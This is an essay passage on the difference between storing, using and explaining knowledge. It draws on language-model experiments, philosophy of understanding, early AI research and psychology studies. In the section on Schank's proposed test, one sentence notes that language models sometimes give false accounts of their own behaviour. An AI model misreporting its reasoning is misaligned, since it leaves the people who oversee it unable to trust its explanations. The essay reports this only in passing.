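Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch so that they could control all of the training text. This text consisted of six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people, such as which company someone worked for, and tested it on the other half. Each model's training had therefore included plenty of similar questions and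 the biography of everyone in the test.

With one biography per person, the model could reproduce the biographies almost word for word but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. When the researchers supplied five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered about 97% correctly, even though the extra biographies contained no new facts.

To find out why, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read specific information from a network's internal activity. In models that had seen varied biographies, a probe could read a person's employer as soon as the model had processed the person's name. In the other models, a probe usually couldn't read the employer until the model reached the point just before the employer's name in the biography. Those models had apparently linked the employer to the whole sequence of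 preceding sentences. They were like Ryle's child, who can recite the multiplication tables from the beginning but can't say what six sevens are.

One variation of the experiment suggests that the models learned a general method of storage. Allen-Zhu and Li included several varied biographies of some people in the training text, but only one of everyone else. The model's accuracy on people with a single biography rose from about 4% to about 87%, although their entries hadn't changed. Mixing questions and answers into the training text from the start also helped a great deal. Both findings are encouraging for commercial models, whose training text presents most well-known facts in many different forms. Obscure facts that appear only once are more likely to be stored in a way the model cannot use.

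### What chain of thought changes

A model may be able to retrieve a fact but not use it. In part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li took models that could reliably state people's dates of birth and asked them whether each person was born in an even-numbered month. Without a chain of thought, the models did little better than guessing unless they had seen very many examples. They did well if they wrote down the month before answering. Learning from examples that included this step was not enough; the models also had to write it out when they answered.

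The network may retrieve the month too late in its processing to use it further before producing a word. Writing down the month puts it in the text the model is reading, so the model can use it as easily as a fact in the prompt.

Models have the same difficulty with questions that combine two facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2025), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as who was married to whom and where each spouse was born, and then asked where a person's spouse was born. The models could usually answer with a chain of thought. Without one, they did no better than chance when they had learned the two facts from separate documents, even though they could state each fact by itself. They did better when both facts had appeared in the same document, or when one of the two was a real fact learned in the model's original training.

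Language models can sometimes combine stored facts without writing out their reasoning, and recent models are better at it. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported results on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 answered about 10% of these two-fact questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro, a much newer model, answered about 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered only about a third of the questions that combined three facts.

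Chain of thought can't always help, however. Allen-Zhu and Li also asked their models to name a person from the details in the biography, and the models failed almost completely, with or without intermediate steps. To answer "Who was born in Princeton on 2 October 1996?", a model could in principle list everyone it has read about and check each one, but that would be very slow, and without a first clue to the name it has no more useful steps to write down.

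*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested how much this still matters for leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts in the test, so most of their remaining errors were failures to recall facts they had stored. These failures were especially common for obscure facts and reversed questions, and letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of them. Based on these results, the reversal curse is milder than it was in 2023 but hasn't gone away.

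### Facts that show up only inside the network

Researchers can sometimes find a fact in a model's internal activity even though the model almost never states it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked three openly available models factual questions, collected many candidate answers to each question, and measured how often different methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Some methods used only the model's observable outputs, such as the probability it gave each answer or its reply when asked whether the answer was right. Another used a probe on the model's internal activity.

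The probe did better on all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. In some cases it ranked the correct answers perfectly even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

The model's internal activity distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but its ordinary way of choosing words made poor use of the distinction. The probe seems to have supplied access to that distinction. A sceptic might object that the answers came from the probe instead. Newell raised a version of this worry when he noted that if a programmer rearranges a program's processes and it then finds the right move, some of the programmer's own knowledge has probably got into it. But the researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it is hard to see how it could have contained the answer to this one.

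If the model can't state the answer, recognise it reliably or draw conclusions from it, then it stores the fact but doesn't know it in Newell's sense or in Ryle's, although an engineer could extract the fact with a probe.

### From "cannot use it here" to "does not know it"

People also fail to use facts they know. Most people can say when their closest friends were born, but if someone asks them who was born on 2 October, they may be unable to answer until they go through their friends one at a time. They can recite the alphabet easily but still hesitate over which letter comes before Q.

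Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone measured this effect in 1966. Students listened to lists of words grouped into categories, such as animals or weapons, and then wrote down as many as they could. Those who saw the category names during the test remembered considerably more words than those who had only a blank sheet. When the second group then saw the category names, they produced words they had missed the first time, so those words must have been in their memories all along. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words available but not accessible, which is Newell's distinction applied to people.

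So failing to use a fact on a single question is poor evidence that a system doesn't know it. The evidence is stronger if the system also fails when the tester starts from the other end of the fact, gives it time to write out intermediate steps, or offers it several answers and asks which is right. Someone who can't recall the fact when asked about 2 October will usually pass at least one of these tests. If a system fails them all, that is good evidence that it doesn't know the fact, even if a probe can find the fact inside it.

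The comparison with people has limits. A person who remembers hearing that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can normally say straight away who composed it. She may be slower in that direction, but she does better than chance, and GPT-3 did not. Someone who read thirty versions of a sentence and could use it in only one direction would have learned it in an unusually narrow way. GPT-3 still seems to have known the facts, since it could answer in the direction it had learned, even in words it hadn't seen, but it could use them for much less than a person could.

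By contrast, the biography models whose training data described each person only once did not know where people worked, on the ability view, because their range of responses was too narrow. They could produce a person's employer almost only when given the text that had come before it in training, and they could do little with it except print it in its usual place. An engineer could improve such a model by instructing it to recite the whole biography before answering, provided that it could also learn to pick the answer out of its recitation. The model and the instruction together would then know where people worked, although the engineer would have added no facts about them.

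## Why being able to explain is taken as a sign of understanding

Watching a guide lead people to the right town doesn't show whether he knows the way or only has a correct opinion about it. In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates compares a man who knows the way to Larisa with a man who has never been there but has a correct opinion about the way. Socrates says the second man is just as good a guide as long as his opinion stays correct. Meno then wonders why anyone should prize knowledge more than correct opinion.

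Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works could supposedly move. An untied statue isn't worth much, because it runs away. True opinions also run away, until their owner ties them down by working out the reason. Lamb translates this working out as "causal reasoning". The translation in Haslanger's *Text Analysis Presentation*, a handout for a philosophy class, has "an account of the reason why".

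If a stranger insists that Larisa lies in the other direction, the man with the correct opinion may well believe him, but someone who knows that Larisa is on a river and that the road follows the river will not. Plato's argument is therefore partly about action, since a person who knows the reason is more likely to keep doing the right thing. A defender of the test of use could accept all of this argument.

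Socrates goes on to say that Themistocles and other successful statesmen ruled by correct opinion, and that this is why they couldn't make other people like themselves. He compares them to soothsayers, who say many true things without knowing anything about what they are saying.

Aristotle also took the ability to teach as a sign of knowledge. In the first chapter of his *Metaphysics*, he says that master craftsmen are wiser than the labourers under them because they know the causes of what they do. In his medical example, a person with experience knows that a remedy helped Callias and Socrates when they had a certain illness, while a person with the craft knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that illness. Yet he adds that the experienced person often gets better results than someone who has only the theory, because a doctor has to cure a particular person rather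 than people in general.

Aristotle calls teaching a sign of knowledge, so he seems to treat it as evidence of knowledge and not as knowledge itself. The evidence is imperfect, since a master may fail to teach because her pupils are lazy or because the craft takes years of practice.

### What counts as an account

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Theaetetus defines knowledge as true belief with an account, and the speakers then try three times to say what an account is (*Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

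They first consider whether giving an account just means putting a thought into words. But almost anyone with a true belief can do that, so it would not separate knowledge from true belief.

They then suppose that an account lists a thing's elements. The poet Hesiod said that a wagon has a hundred pieces. In the text at Perseus, an online library of ancient literature, Socrates says that he couldn't name them all, and that most people would be satisfied if they could say "wheels, axle, body, rims, yoke". But even a complete list isn't enough. A boy who is learning to write may spell "Theaetetus" correctly, letter by letter, and then begin "Theodorus" with a T instead of a Th. He has listed every element of the first name, but his mistake in the second shows that he doesn't know how to spell the syllable they share.

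Finally, they consider that an account might state what distinguishes a thing from everything else, as when someone says that the sun is the brightest body in the sky. Socrates objects that a person must already have some idea of the difference to have a true belief about the sun. If the account requires her to *know* the difference, then the definition of knowledge is circular. The dialogue ends in an impasse, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

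The boy's spelling mistake still suggests that the way to find out whether someone knows more than a list is to give her a new case.

### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills made new cases part of her account of understanding. Suppose that q is the reason why p. According to Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2015), someone who understands why p believes that p and that q is why p, and can also:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why p;
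2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude that p, or that p is probable, from the information that q;
4. conclude that p′ from the information that q′, where p′ and q′ are similar to p and q but not the same;
5. give the right explanation, q, when she has the information that p;
6. give the right explanation, q′, when she has the information that p′.

For example, let p be that ice floats on water, and let q be that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense than water. A pupil who understands why ice floats could do the following:

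1. When her teacher says that a kilogram of ice takes up more room than a kilogram of water, she sees what this has to do with floating.
2. She tells her little brother that an ice cube is too light for its size to stay under.
3. If she had never seen ice but learned that water expands as it freezes, she could work out that ice would float.
4. When she hears that candle wax shrinks as it sets, she concludes that a lump of solid wax will sink in melted wax.
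5. Asked why ice floats, she picks out its density and not its coldness or its smooth surface.
6. Shown an ice cube lying at the bottom of a glass of pure alcohol, she says that alcohol must be less dense than ice.

The list contains both tests. The pupil meets the test of explanation by explaining in her own words and by explaining why ice floats on water but sinks in alcohol, and the test of use by working out what wax will do. But the only use in the list is inference, and she doesn't have to act on her conclusions. In *Explanation, understanding, and control*, Smith (2014) adds something close to a requirement to act, proposing that understanding why something is so requires having a successful explanation in mind and being able to form rational intentions with it across a range of conditions. On his account, the pupil should also be able to decide to leave space at the top of a jar of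 soup before she freezes it.

A pupil who has memorised the sentence "ice floats because it is less dense than water" meets few of the criteria on the list. She can give the right explanation if someone asks the usual question in the usual words, but she can't put it in her own words or work out the cases of the wax and the alcohol.

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, describes a biology student who is harder to catch. In many populations animals don't mate at random, so inbreeding and the random loss of genes go faster than a simple model predicts. Biologists often keep the simple model and enter a smaller number of animals, the "effective population". One textbook formula covers herds with unequal numbers of males and females:

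Nₑ = 4MF / (M + F)

Here M is the number of breeding males and F the number of breeding females. With 10 stags and 90 hinds, the effective population is 4 × 10 × 90 / 100 = 36. The herd of 100 therefore loses genetic variety about as fast as an ideal herd of 36.

Strevens's student memorizes the formulas and when to use each one, and she answers all the straightforward questions correctly. Strevens thinks her understanding is still limited, because she doesn't know why she needs any number other than the real one. A student who did understand could say that every fawn gets half its genes from one of only ten fathers. The two students would get the same marks on routine questions, but asking them to explain is the quickest way to tell them apart.

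Philosophers have often concluded from lists like Hills's that understanding is a kind of know-how. Sullivan disagrees, arguing that constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions take the same cognitive abilities as ordinary knowledge of facts. If so, the pupil who can only recite the sentence about ice may not fully know what she is reciting, let alone understand it.

### What would have happened otherwise

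The philosopher of science James Woodward asked what an explanation needs to support answers about new cases. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argued that it has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions by showing how the outcome would have changed if someone had altered the factors it mentions.

One of his examples is a block sliding down a ramp. Gravity pulls the block straight down with a force mg, where m is its mass and g is the strength of gravity. If the ramp is at an angle θ, the part of this force that acts along the ramp is mg sin θ. The part that presses the block into the ramp is mg cos θ, and the ramp pushes back just as hard. Friction is some fraction μ of that push. Subtracting the friction and dividing by the mass gives the acceleration:

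a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

With θ at 30 degrees and μ at 0.2, the block accelerates at about 3.2 metres per second per second. Someone who understands this can say what would happen on a steeper ramp (at 45 degrees, the acceleration is about 5.5), on an oiled ramp, or on the Moon. She can also say that a heavier block would accelerate at the same rate, because mass cancels out of the equation.

Woodward's requirement excludes some arguments that look like explanations. Carl Hempel defended an older theory that treated an explanation as an inference from a law and particular facts. Wesley Salmon's counterexample is a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills and doesn't become pregnant. Nobody who regularly takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the conclusion follows. But he wouldn't have become pregnant without them either, so they don't explain why he didn't.

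Robert Nozick suggested, in a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, that explanation shows how a thing is actually connected with other things, while understanding places it in a network of possibilities. Woodward's questions are a way to find out how much of that network someone knows.

Questions about what would change in a different situation are particularly good at exposing rote learning. Strevens points out that beginners in physics often leave out a ramp's push on the block resting on it, since the ramp doesn't look as if it is doing anything. A student can learn to draw the arrow for this force correctly for every ramp in the exam. But if she is asked what would change if the block lay in a bowl or leaned against a wall, she may put the arrows in the wrong places.

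However, a spreadsheet containing the formula can answer questions about steeper ramps, and few people would say it understands ramps. It can't identify which factor mattered in a particular case or answer a question about the bowl. So the questions have to require more than changing the numbers in a formula to reveal much about understanding.

Answering these questions well is still better evidence of understanding than giving an explanation that people find satisfying. Hempel warned that an answer can resolve someone's puzzlement and still be scientifically worthless. Conspiracy theories, for example, leave many people feeling that they understand. Henk de Regt later distinguished this feeling from understanding, and argued that a person can have either without the other.

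### Giving reasons for what one says

The test of explanation also requires people to give reasons for their claims. The best-known defence of this requirement comes from Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas.

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Its reports may be as reliable as a person's. But a person who says "That's red" knows that it follows from "That's scarlet", that it implies "That's coloured", and that it rules out "That's green". The parrot doesn't connect its squawk with anything else it might say. Strevens quotes Brandom's conclusion that understanding a concept just is being able to place it in a network of inferences.

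In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars described John, a young man who sells neckties. After his shop gets electric light, John tells a friend that a tie is green. The friend takes it outside, where it is plainly blue. John learns that the shop's light changes how colours look, and from then on he says only that such ties look green indoors. Sellars thought that someone has to know facts like this to have the concept of green. On his view, to say that a person knows something is to place her in a space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says".

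The parrot example doesn't show that understanding a claim requires being able to justify it. The parrot can't say what supports its claim, but it also can't draw conclusions from it, and that failure of use would be enough to explain why we deny that it understands. A better example would be someone who can draw conclusions from a claim but can't support it. A man might know that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066 but have forgotten where he learned the date. He can work out that the battle came before Magna Carta and that nobody there had a gun, but if someone asks for his reasons, he can only say that everybody knows the date. He still seems to understand perfectly well what he is saying.

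Brandom can allow for this, because he thinks speakers are often entitled to a claim until someone gives them a reason to doubt it. Suppose a historian produces a document that dates the battle to 1067. The man should see that this counts against what he said, and that he must now choose between the document and his memory. So to understand a claim, a person only has to know what would count for or against it, even if she has no proof at hand.

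### How AI researchers adopted the test

Roger Schank, who led AI research at Yale in the 1970s and 1980s, proposed in *Explanation Patterns* (1986) that a program should show that it understands by explaining what it did and why. He offered this as an alternative to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people talking to it can't tell it from a human.

Schank and Slade (1985), in *Education and Computers*, illustrate why a correct answer isn't enough to show understanding. A teacher asks for the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. One boy remembers a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5. Another squares the two sides, adds 9 to 16, and takes the square root of 25. A third, who was daydreaming during the lesson, draws the triangle carefully, sees that the missing side is slightly longer than 4, and guesses 5 because he expects a whole number.

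Schank and Slade prefer the boy with the drawing. In their view, the boy with the formula barely had to think, since a programmer could put the formula into a computer in a few minutes. This seems a little unfair. If the sides had been 4 and 5, the answer would have been about 6.4, and the boy with the drawing would have got it wrong by expecting a whole number. The boy with the formula might also have been able to prove it. The teacher could find out only by asking each boy how he got his answer and why his method works.

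Schank (1991), in *Where's the AI?*, compares people who play chess with programs that search through enormous numbers of moves. He says the people seem to understand the game and can explain their strategies.

Schank's group also built programs that produced explanations. Schank and Leake (1989) describe how people often explain a new event by remembering an old explanation and adapting it, and how a program called SWALE did the same. Swale was a successful racehorse that died suddenly in 1984. The program could recall Jim Fixx, a well-known runner with a diseased heart who died while jogging, and suggest that Swale had a hidden heart defect and died from the exertion of racing. This is more impressive than reciting a stored answer because the program had to adapt the explanation to a horse.

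SWALE explained events in the world, such as a racehorse's death, but to pass Schank's proposed test a program must explain why it did something itself. A program could explain the horse's death well and still give a false account of its own behavior, as language models sometimes do.

Jordi Bieger and Kristinn Thórisson made explanation one test among four. In 2017 Bieger and Thórisson, in *Evaluating Understanding*, proposed that a system that understands something should be able to predict it, achieve goals with it, explain it, and create or re-create it. Their main example is an electronic circuit that adds three binary digits, with delays between some of the parts:

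* **Prediction.** The tester gives the system the state of some parts of the circuit and asks about others. The questions can run backwards as well as forwards. For example, an AND gate is on only if both its inputs are on, so if its output is on, the system should infer that both inputs were.
* **Achieving goals.** The system has to turn on a certain output before a deadline while keeping another part of the circuit off. It controls two of the three inputs and can only watch the third. It therefore has to work out when the signal from the third input will arrive, and set the other two to suit.
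* **Explanation.** Suppose one input of an AND gate has been on all along, the other has just come on, and so the output comes on. If someone asks why, the system should pick out the input that changed.
* **Re-creation.** The system has to build an OR gate, which is on if either input is on, from an AND gate and three NOT gates, which reverse a signal. The solution is to reverse both inputs, put them through the AND gate, and reverse the result. The output is then off only when both of the original inputs are off.

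Bieger and Thórisson think that understanding something means having an accurate model of how its parts depend on one another and on other things. Their four tests can therefore only indicate understanding. They accept that a system without understanding might pass some of them. For example, a system that knows only which events tend to go together can often predict well. But they think such a system is unlikely to pass all four.

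They set a demanding standard for explanation. The system has to select what answers the question, at the right level of detail, and then be able to go deeper, so a printout of everything it knows isn't enough. If it says that a picture shows a dog because there are two ears and a tail, the tester can ask why it thinks that is an ear. The tester can also change the situation, for instance by asking someone who claims to understand tennis how she would play it in very weak gravity.

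But Bieger and Thórisson don't require the explanation to be in English, or even in words. A system could explain a circuit's behavior by acting on the circuit and showing which parts cause that behavior. Allowing such explanations helps with several objections to the test.

### Understanding without an explanation

Peter Lipton argued in *Understanding without Explanation* (2009) that people can get the benefits of an explanation without having one. One of his examples is the apparent backward motion of the planets. Every couple of years Mars seems to stop, move backwards across the sky for some weeks, and then go forward again. Someone who plays with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, can see that this happens when the Earth overtakes Mars. Lipton counts something as an explanation only if a person could put it into words, but he thinks she may understand the motion even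 if she can't put what she has learned into words.

If Bieger and Thórisson are right that people can explain by doing, this example is much weaker. She can turn the handle until the Earth draws level with Mars, stop, and point. This identifies the cause, and a friend could learn from it. The example still counts against requiring Hills's second ability, at least if "in her own words" is meant literally.

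Lipton's other examples are harder to answer in this way. Galileo imagined tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavy things fell faster, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair is heavier than either stone, so it should also fall faster. Since it can't do both, heavy and light stones must fall at the same rate. Lipton says that someone who follows the argument gains understanding, because she sees that things couldn't be otherwise. Yet she doesn't learn the cause from it. The stones fall together because gravity pulls harder on the heavier stone in exact proportion to how much harder that stone is to accelerate.

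Kareem Khalifa has replied that explanation is still the ideal, and that we should judge other sources of understanding by how close they come to providing what a good explanation would. This seems right about Galileo's argument. A student who knows only that argument understands something, but she would understand more if she also knew about the two effects of mass. If Khalifa is right, someone who can't explain may still understand, though probably less well than she could.

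### Recognising instead of explaining

Strevens keeps the link between understanding and explanation but doesn't require anyone to explain anything. On his view, a person understands why something happens when she grasps a correct explanation of it, which means she can recognise the explanation's components and how they fit together. She grasps a property, such as being a dog, to the extent that she can recognise instances of it.

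He prefers this to the view that grasping something means knowing its definition. The student who memorises the definition of effective population but can't use it in her problem sets shows that knowing a definition isn't sufficient. It doesn't seem necessary either. Entomologists understood a great deal about how insects evolved without settling what makes something an insect. A dog owner can understand an explanation of why dogs have such a good sense of smell even if her views about what defines a dog are vague or wrong, as long as she can recognise one.

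This is plausible, but it gives a strange result for Brandom's parrot, which recognises red things very well. Strevens could say that the parrot grasps redness to some degree but doesn't understand *why* anything is red, because it has no explanation whose parts it could recognise. He and Brandom would then disagree less than they seem to, since Strevens is asking what it takes to understand why something happens and Brandom what it takes to understand a word.

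The practical difference is that a tester who follows Strevens would show a student situations and ask her where the relevant force or property is, which she could answer by pointing. The situations still have to be unfamiliar, since a student who has practised on ramps can already point to the right place on a ramp.

### Where reasons run out

Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that reasons come to an end. Suppose a teacher asks a pupil why he wrote 1,002 after 1,000, and he says that he is adding two each time. If she asks why writing 1,002 counts as adding two, he may be able to say something about how numbers work, but if she keeps asking, he will soon run out of reasons. Wittgenstein writes that in this position he is inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

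An earlier version of the problem appears in Plato's *Theaetetus*. Socrates considers the theory that we can give an account of a syllable by naming its letters, but can give no account of a letter. If knowledge requires an account, nobody knows the letters, and it is hard to see how someone could know a syllable made of things she doesn't know. Socrates objects that when he and Theaetetus learned to read, they first learned to tell the letters apart by eye and ear. This ability to tell letters apart is close to what Strevens means by recognition.

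The test of explanation can only require reasons up to some point, because nobody can give a reason for everything. In Strevens's example, Newton could work out where forces act between solid objects, even in unfamiliar cases, but couldn't explain why solids are rigid. Strevens thinks rigidity was a further question, so being unable to answer it wasn't a gap in Newton's grasp of those forces. Newton could still understand why a block slides down a ramp.

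Wittgenstein's point is a stronger objection to the view that understanding consists *only* in being able to explain. When the pupil has run out of reasons, the remaining evidence that he understands "add two" is that he goes on to write 1,004 and 1,006, so his understanding has to be judged by how he uses the rule.

### Animals and infants

Ancient philosophers told a story about a hunting dog that comes to where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. If the story is true, the dog seems to have used what it learned from the first two roads. Neither the dog nor a one-year-old who crawls round a sofa to reach a toy could explain their choice of route.

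Sellars and Brandom would accept that neither the dog nor the baby understands in the full sense. Sellars held that all awareness of facts depends on language. Brandom distinguishes being awake and responsive, as animals and people both are, from grasping concepts. On his view, grasping concepts requires giving and asking for reasons. This position is consistent, but it makes it hard to describe what the dog and the baby can do, and to explain how a child who understands nothing at ten months understands so much by three years.

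It seems better to say that they understand a little. We already need degrees of understanding to describe people, as the cases of the litmus paper and the onions suggested. A dog that could find its way by elimination in many settings would have something like the third and fourth of Hills's abilities, but none of those that involve explaining.

The exclusion of animals and infants is a serious objection only if the ability to explain is necessary for understanding. If it is merely a sign of understanding, failing to explain is evidence of not understanding only when the creature could have explained itself had it understood. A dog can't explain anything whether or not it understands, so its silence isn't evidence either way. But when a physics student or a language model speaks fluently about everything else, failing to explain something is evidence of not understanding it.

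## People who can act without explaining, or explain without acting

Ryle made up both of his examples, the wit who can't state the rules he follows and the soldier who can't apply the rules he knows. Psychologists have looked for real adults and children who seem able only to act on some piece of information, or only to explain it, though they speak well about other things.

### Running a sugar factory

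Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to run a simulated factory. On each turn the player chooses how many workers to hire and then sees how much sugar the factory has made. In most versions the target is 9,000 tons. The computer works out the output from a rule that players never see:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁ + N

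Here Pₜ is the output in thousands of tons, Wₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, Pₜ₋₁ is the output on the previous turn, and N is −1, 0 or +1 at random. Output can't go below 1,000 tons or above 12,000, and a turn counts as a hit if the output is within 1,000 tons of the target.

The game starts with 600 workers and 6,000 tons, so a new player may well guess that 900 workers will make 9,000 tons. Without the random part, her first six turns might go like this:

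| Turn | Workers | Calculation | Output in tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 18 − 6 = 12 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 700 | 14 − 12 = 2 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 900 | 18 − 2 = 16, over the limit | 12,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 18 − 12 = 6 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 800 | 16 − 6 = 10 | 10,000 (hit) |
| 6 | 900 | 18 − 10 = 8 | 8,000 (hit) |

The same 900 workers have made 12,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tons, because output also depends on the previous turn. Someone who knew the rule could set 2W − P equal to 9 and get W = (9 + P)/2. At 6,000 tons this gives 7.5, or 750 workers, so she should hire 700 or 800, and either would count as a hit if the random part were zero.

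Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at running such systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Instruction improved their answers but not their control. People seemed to resemble Ryle's wit after practice and his soldier after instruction. However, instruction did improve control if people also had to talk aloud while they worked, although talking aloud without instruction made no difference.

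Later studies found mixed effects of practice. In *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey trained 20 volunteers, who averaged 8.2 hits in their first 40 turns and 13.0 in their next 40. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) gave 38 students two blocks of 30 turns. The students' scores rose only from about 7.6 hits to about 9.1, which could easily have been chance.

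### What the players had learned

Players who can't describe the rule show use without explanation only if they were using the rule, and most probably weren't. Dienes and Fahey argue that players build something like a look-up table of what worked before. A player who knew the equation could have chosen well at any output level. But in an earlier experiment, Dienes and Fahey found that trained players chose well at levels where they had already succeeded and did no better than chance at levels they had never met.

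Fum and Stocco (2003), in *Outcome Evaluation and Procedural Knowledge in Implicit Learning*, doubt that the table is a complete explanation. They changed the target from 9,000 tons to 3,000 halfway through. A memory of which choices led to 9,000 tons should have been nearly useless after that, yet these players averaged 12.8 hits on the new target, compared with about 10 for players who started on it. Fum and Stocco think people learn to favour simple strategies, such as repeating whatever just worked. That strategy would work for the player in the table. If she kept hiring 900 workers, her output would alternate between 10,000 and 8,000 tons, and every turn would be a hit until the random part disrupted the pattern.

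On either account, players never learned what they would need to answer questions about how the factory works. Berry and Broadbent had also found that the best controllers gave the worst answers, which some psychologists took as a sign of two competing ways of learning. Buchner and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. There are 144 combinations of output and workforce, and their students met only about 20 of them in a block. Good players see even fewer because they reach the target early and stay there. Bad players see more, so they are better prepared for questions such as what happens when output is 6,000 tons and the workforce is 900. Buchner and colleagues found this pattern in two experiments, though only under certain conditions.

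Some of what players learn seems hard to put into words. Dienes and Fahey describe a study in which Stanley, Mathews and colleagues (1989) stopped players after every ten turns and asked them for complete instructions on how to play. Other people then tried to follow transcripts of these instructions. The transcripts helped only if the players had given the instructions at least four blocks after their own play improved. Players apparently improved before they worked out what they were doing. In some other tasks, people can give adequate instructions as soon as they improve.

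An open request to explain is also a poor way to find out what someone knows. In experiments on artificial grammars, people study strings of letters such as VTVTM and then judge whether new strings follow the same hidden rules. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of this research, cites a small experiment in which people classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were literally guessing. But Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) found that people could recognise nearly all the pairs of letters in the strings they had studied. Knowing these pairs is enough to reject many of the strings that break the rules. As in Tulving and Pearlstone's memory experiment, people showed more of what they knew when asked a more specific question.

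### Three-year-olds and the shape game

Young children seem to show the opposite. In *An Age-Related Dissociation between Knowing Rules and Using Them* (1996), Zelazo, Frye and Rapus gave three-year-olds cards to sort. Suppose one tray is marked with a blue star and the other with a red truck, and the child's cards show blue trucks and red stars. In the colour game, a blue truck goes in the tray with the blue star. After a few cards, the experimenter says they are now playing the shape game, in which trucks go with the truck and stars with the star.

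After sorting cards by colour, most three-year-olds who are told to sort by shape instead can say where the trucks go and point to the right tray. But when the experimenter hands them a blue truck, they put it with the blue star, even though she repeats the new rules before each card. Children make the same kind of mistake when they sort by shape first. Most can switch by the age of four or five.

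The finding that children keep sorting by the old rule is very reliable, and Doebel and Zelazo's meta-analysis (2015) covered 69 reports of the task and its variants. It is less clear that the children know a rule they can't use. Munakata and Yerys pointed out in *All Together Now* (2001) that "Where do the trucks go?" mentions only shape, whereas the card in the child's hand is also blue. When they asked where the *blue* trucks go in the shape game, three-year-olds did about as badly on the questions as on the cards. Much of the gap between knowing and doing had come from asking questions that were easier than the sorting task.

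Zelazo's own explanation is that three-year-olds have both rules but can't yet relate them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sticking to the Rules*, he thinks they lack a higher rule for choosing between the two. *The development of executive function in early childhood* (Zelazo, Muller and colleagues, 2003) reports nine experiments that tested this theory. The theory implies that these children don't fully understand the instructions, since "in the shape game, trucks go here" is only useful to someone who can keep track of which game she is playing.

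The main alternative explanation is that the children understand the instructions but can't stop following the old habit. Kirkham, Cruess and Diamond (2003) found that more three-year-olds switched correctly if they had to name the relevant feature of each card before sorting it. A child can already see that a card shows a truck, so saying "truck" probably helps by drawing her attention away from the colour.

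A different task shows how much self-control can matter. Simpson and Carroll (2018), in *Young children can overcome their weak inhibitory control*, tested 24 children aged between three years and four years two months. The children had to point to a picture of the moon when the experimenter said "sun", and to the sun when the experimenter said "moon". They were right less than half the time. The same children were right more than 90% of the time when they had to point to whichever of two boxes didn't contain a sticker. They could evidently follow an instruction to point to the other one, so something else must explain their errors with the pictures. Simpson and Carroll think that hearing "sun" prompts children to point at the sun, and that children this young struggle to resist.

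Memory is a less promising explanation of children's failures, at least in simple sorting. In *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, children of about 32 months were better at answering questions about categories, such as things found inside and outside a house, than at sorting pictures into those categories. Reminders didn't help with the sorting. The gap was gone by 36 months. The experiment had only 12 children in each group.

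### Newton's laws and a dropped ball

Physics students are the closest real equivalent of Ryle's soldier. Under Newton's third law, two interacting bodies push on each other equally hard. Around 1990, the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that his students could recite this law, but many still thought a heavy truck hitting a small car pushes harder on the car than the car does on the truck.

Many students also get simple motions wrong. In *Intuitive Physics* (1983), Michael McCloskey describes asking students where a ball will land if someone drops it while walking. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed as it falls, so it lands ahead of the point where she let go. Only 45% said so. Another 49% thought it would fall straight down, and 6% thought it would land behind that point. McCloskey found such mistakes even among students who had taken physics courses.

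Ordinary teaching does little about this. Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 62 physics courses with 6,542 students, most of whom took the same multiple-choice test of basic ideas about force and motion before and after the course. In traditional lecture courses, the average class made up 23% of the marks it had missed the first time, compared with 48% in courses with frequent discussion and immediate feedback.

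But a student can recite a law without being able to explain anything with it. When McCloskey interviewed students, many said that a moving object carries a force inside it which gradually runs out. This is close to a medieval theory and contradicts Newton, but it fits their predictions fairly well. Someone who believes it may think that a ball being carried has no such force, and so will drop straight down when released. These students can explain their answers and they act on their explanations, but they can't use the law they learned for the exam. A teacher would discover this as quickly by asking them to explain the ball's fall as by asking them to predict it.

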